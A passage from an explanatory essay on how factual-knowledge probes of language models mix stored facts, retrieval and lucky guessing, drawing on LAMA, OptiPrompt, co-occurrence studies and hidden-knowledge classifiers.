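A tester then trains a prompt on other facts, which raises e to 0.80 and g to 0.30. The score becomes 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.50. There are now 8 misses and 18 lucky answers, so the score is above k, although the model still holds the same 40 facts. Of the 19 points gained, 4 come from better elicitation and 15 from additional lucky answers.

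The equation leaves out lucky guesses on facts that the model holds but the probe fails to retrieve. If guesses on these facts succeed at the same rate g, they add 0.6 points to the first score and 2.4 to the second.

Better retrieval also means that less guessing is needed to raise the score above k. With e at 0.70, the score in this example would stay below k as long as g was under 0.20. With e at 0.80, the limit falls to about 0.13. If a prompt retrieved every stored fact, a single lucky answer would push the score above k. Jiang and colleagues' "tighter lower bound" is therefore a lower bound only if g stays very low while e rises.

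### Three accounts of the same two scores

The equation has three unknowns and the score is only one number, so very different models can get the same score. In each of these invented cases, the score rises from 31% to 50% when the tester trains a prompt.

| Facts held (k) | Retrieval (e) | Correct without the fact (g) | Gain from elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% → 80% | 2.5% → 5% | 18 of 19 points |
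| 40% | 70% → 80% | 5% → 30% | 4 of 19 points |
| 20% | 75% → 90% | 20% → 40% | 3 of 19 points |

In the first case, both scores are lower bounds. In the last, both are overestimates.

Petroni et al. and Jiang et al. had something like the first case in mind. They stressed that poor wording, such as the faulty *citizenship* template, keeps e low. But Petroni et al. also warned about words that often occur together, so they didn't assume g was zero.

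Zhong and colleagues showed that training can raise g, which separates the second case from the first. They didn't claim that this explained all of the gain, and OptiPrompt's improvement on the hard facts suggests that e rose too. Cao and colleagues come closest to the third case, since they held that guessing explains most of the success of prompts on LAMA. The lower scores on WIKI-UNI support them to the extent that its facts aren't simply harder.

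A probe score may be a lower bound for some relations and an overestimate for others, so an average over 41 relations can hide errors in both directions. The manual *citizenship* prompt scored zero, which can't be an overestimate. A *genre* prompt that nearly always produces "jazz" will overestimate what BERT holds unless BERT holds the genres of more than half the musicians.

An estimate of g allows a safer calculation. Since e can't be more than 1, the score can't be more than k + (1 − k) × g, and so

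k ≥ (score − g) / (1 − g)

For the model that holds 40 facts, the tester can be sure that it holds at least 27.4% of the facts with the manual prompt and at least 28.6% with the trained one. The trained prompt raises the score by 19 points but raises this lower bound by about one point.

It is hard to estimate g, the share of facts missing from the model that a probe still guesses correctly. If we use the word-counting classifier's 24.6% as g for OptiPrompt, its score of 48.6% implies that BERT-base held at least 32% of LAMA's facts. This estimate depends on whether 24.6% is the right value. If BERT learned clues in names during pretraining, g would be higher. But if BERT holds more of the predictable facts, the ones it lacks may be harder to guess, which would make g lower.

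### Answers that follow word co-occurrence

Lucky answers can come from the model's pretraining text as well as from the probe's training data. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in ___" with whichever city appears most often near Obama's name in its pretraining text. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tested for this in 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families. They counted the sentences in Wikipedia and the book collection used to train BERT that mention each subject together with each possible object.

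They then compared the object that most often appears in the same sentence as the subject with the next most common one, adjusting for roughly how many sentences each subject-object pair shares. To find out whether the models were using the relation at all, they added prompts that call for the same type of answer but change the meaning, such as "X is not located in ___" and "X never listens to ___ music".

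An object was an estimated 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's answer because it was the one that co-occurred most often with the subject. The effect was 0.3 points in a BERT with random weights. It was 0.2 points for a simulated model that always gives the correct answer, so accurate recall alone would not produce the effect seen in BERT-base.

The effect varied greatly between relations. These are averages over 25 versions of BERT-base trained from different random starting points.

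| Relation | Effect of being the most frequent companion |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | 57.7 points |
| Capital of | 57.6 points |
| Continent | 50.8 points |
| Place of birth | 1.9 points |
| Occupation | 0.0 points |

Correct answers for *capital of*, which had looked like one of the clearest cases of recall, may reflect how often the names appear together. A capital city naturally appears most often with its own country. Paris, for example, shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany. In one of the study's examples, the model answers "France" whether the prompt says that Paris is the capital of a country or that it is not.

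The wording of the prompt also mattered, so co-occurrence didn't decide every answer. Safari, Apple's web browser, appears most often with Apple, and the model gave "Apple" for "Safari is a product of ___". But it gave the strange answer "Boeing" for "Safari was sold to ___".

The effect was only 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves on the same text as BERT. That model relied more than BERT-base on which objects often occur with the prompt's wording, whoever the subject is (16.6 points, compared with 12.4).

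The researchers estimated cause and effect from existing text because a direct experiment, which would change the word counts and retrain the models, was too expensive. The estimates depend on a diagram of influences that the researchers drew up themselves, and they acknowledge that an influence missing from the diagram could bias the results.

### Does an association count as a fact?

Suppose a model answers "Florence" for Dante's birthplace only because the two names often appear together. It has stored an association between Dante and Florence, but not the fact that he was born there.

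Elazar and colleagues argue that if the pretraining text states a fact, a model that relies on co-occurrence has failed to learn it in a general form. If the text doesn't state the fact, they consider an educated guess reasonable. Because LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, Elazar and colleagues count reliance on co-occurrence as a failure there.

Whether a score is a lower bound can depend on the definition of knowledge. Suppose that, for 10 of the 40 facts in the invented example, the model holds only an association between subject and object. If those associations count as knowledge, k is 0.40 and the manual prompt's score of 0.31 is too low. If they don't, k is 0.30 and the score is slightly too high.

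A fact triple includes a relation, so the stricter definition fits better. It also suggests testing a model on two relations that have different answers for the same subject. Dante was born in Florence and died in Ravenna. If a model answers "Florence" for both places, it has probably not stored Florence specifically as his birthplace, but if it gets both right, it has stored more than one association. The test works less well for capitals, where a second relation with a different answer is harder to find. A prompt containing "not" is a poor substitute because the model may just handle negation badly.

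### Giving the model the original text

Recent work suggests that e is still well below 1 in much larger models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to find out whether a wrong answer means that the model lacks the fact or only that it failed to retrieve it.

They call a fact *encoded* if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. For example, to test the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money, the model gets the article's opening up to the words "along with bassist" and has to continue it. In a second task, it gets nearly the same text followed by a question about the bassist. Each model answers eight times, and it passes a task if more than half of the answers that can be marked right or wrong are right. The fact counts as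 encoded if the model passes either task.

An encoded fact counts as directly recalled only if the model answers four questions about it correctly without the article to refer to. For a fact about who plays bass in a band, two questions ask for the bassist given the band, and the other two ask for the band given the bassist. The model can't write out any reasoning before it answers, though a separate test allows this.

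| Model | Encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the strongest models they tested, frontier models at the start of 2026, encode 95 to 98% of the facts but can't directly recall 26 to 34%. In the equation, this means k is close to 1 and most errors come from e.

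The two standards are not equally strict, which widens the gap. A model that passed each task 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass at least one of two tasks 96% of the time but all four questions only 41% of the time, even if the article text made no difference. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the real distortion is smaller. Still, GPT-5 directly recalled about 65% of its encoded facts by the full standard and 82.9% when only the two questions about the object counted, so about half of the shortfall comes from also requiring the reverse questions.

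### Whether the text gives the answer away

The leading text, which has a median length of 100 words, doesn't contain the answer but can make it easier to guess. Calderon and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen out completions that general knowledge or the text itself would reveal, which left only 35.6% of the candidates.

An example in the screening instructions shows how hard it is to make this distinction. It describes a stadium in Athens that was abandoned in the fourth century, later refurbished, and then hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the ___. The answer is the first modern Olympics. The instructions accept this example because the model has to know which Olympics, though they describe the location as a hint. A reader who had never heard of the stadium could probably work out the answer.

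A manual check wouldn't have caught many facts that models can guess from a clue. The researchers reviewed 237 facts where four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. The models would be unlikely to fail that way on a fact that a clue made too easy. Asking for eight answers doesn't help much either, since a model that guesses from a clue may make the same guess every time.

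However, the lower-bound formula shows that clues alone can't explain the strongest models' results. If GPT-5 could work out from the text half of the facts it didn't hold, it would still have to hold at least 91% of the facts to score 95.3%. Under the same assumption, the larger Gemma model would hold 53% of the facts rather than 76.4%. The smallest Gemma's score of 14.3% also suggests that the text doesn't simply give away the answers, although stronger models are better at using clues.

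The effect of reasoning supports the same conclusion. In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they hadn't encoded. If models passed the first two tasks mostly by using clues in the article, we would expect a smaller difference. But encoded facts may also be easier to infer from related knowledge, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

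Under Calderon and colleagues' definition, Allen-Zhu and Li's network had "encoded" nearly all of its invented biographies, including details it couldn't supply from the person's name alone. This fits the idea that a model holds a fact if some prompt can draw it out, but that prompt may have to include most of the original paragraph.

The questions without the article can also contain clues, because the researchers sometimes added details to make sure that each question had only one answer. In their example, the model has to name the film *directed by Paola Cortellesi* that premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. A model could answer by recalling who directed the film, even if it had stored nothing about the premiere. Such details raise g on the recall questions, so the share of facts the models can recall may be lower than the table shows.

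Multiple-choice scores need even more careful interpretation. When models could choose from four options, they did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the link in both directions. But some options can be easy to eliminate. For example, "Friends Again" is one of the four options in a question about which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again.

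### A classifier that reads the model's internal state

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a trained classifier to look for facts that a model holds but doesn't express. It tested versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. If the expected answer was not among them, they added it. They then scored every answer and calculated

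K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

The paper compares several scoring methods. Some use only the model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer or to the claim that the answer is correct. The classifier instead uses the vector the model computes after reading the question and answer.

One question asks who produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. Gemma's candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The classifier ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, but ranking by probability did so in only three, because Gemma strongly favoured "BMW".

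The classifier had a higher average K than any of the other methods for every model and relation. Its average relative lead over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. K counts pairs, and random scores would get about half of them right, so the 40% lead doesn't mean that the models held 40% more facts than they expressed.

### What the classifier could have learned

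Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on 2,000 other questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, so it raises the same problem as a trained prompt. They took several steps to limit what it could learn.

They removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For spouses, they also ensured that no subject of a training question was an answer in the test, or the reverse, because knowing one half of a marriage gives away the other. They chose relations with many possible answers and dropped questions that contained the expected answer. That last filter misses partial matches, such as the question about the B58, which contains "Volvo" when the answer is "Volvo Buses".

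They also trained the classifier mostly on questions that the model could already answer, using a correct and a wrong answer to each. The classifier therefore couldn't succeed by learning which questions are easy for the model. K also guards against this because it compares only answers to the same question.

These steps don't stop the classifier from learning which answers are common. The same record label can be the correct answer for many artists, and the filters allow it to appear as a correct answer in both the training and test sets. The classifier could then favour that label wherever it appears among the candidates. This can't explain the whole result, because the classifier also did best on questions about spouses, where the same person is rarely the answer to two questions.

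The probe could also have learned what correct answers look like. The correct training answers all matched the dataset's own wording, while the wrong ones were sampled with a setting that makes unusual outputs more likely. A preference for tidy, standard names would help the probe pick out the expected answers that the researchers had added to the test. However, the wrong answers Gekhman and colleagues used came from the model itself, which makes them more plausible than invented ones.

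The classifier did better than ranking answers by the probability the model gives them, which suggests it learned more than those probabilities. Halving the number of training questions made little difference. This fits with the classifier reading out information already in the model, but it might also need little data to learn a preference for a few common labels or a standard format.

Another useful control would be to train the same classifier on the answers with the questions hidden, which would show how well it can rank answers from the answers alone. Shuffling the correct and incorrect labels on the training answers would show how well it does when there is no real pattern to learn.

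In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the expected answer above every wrong one although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. Chance is unlikely to explain this for questions about spouses, where the study's counts imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per question. It is harder to rule out that the classifier may have preferred the dataset's style of naming, because the researchers supplied the expected answer in exactly these cases.

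Accuracy shows the size of the effect better than K does. When the models chose the most probable token at each step, they answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 23.7%, and adding the expected answer to the candidates raised it to 32.0%. The last increase may reflect facts that the models held but almost never produced. However, adding the expected answer also gives the classifier a correct answer to find, so any bias it learned toward such answers would raise g as well as e.
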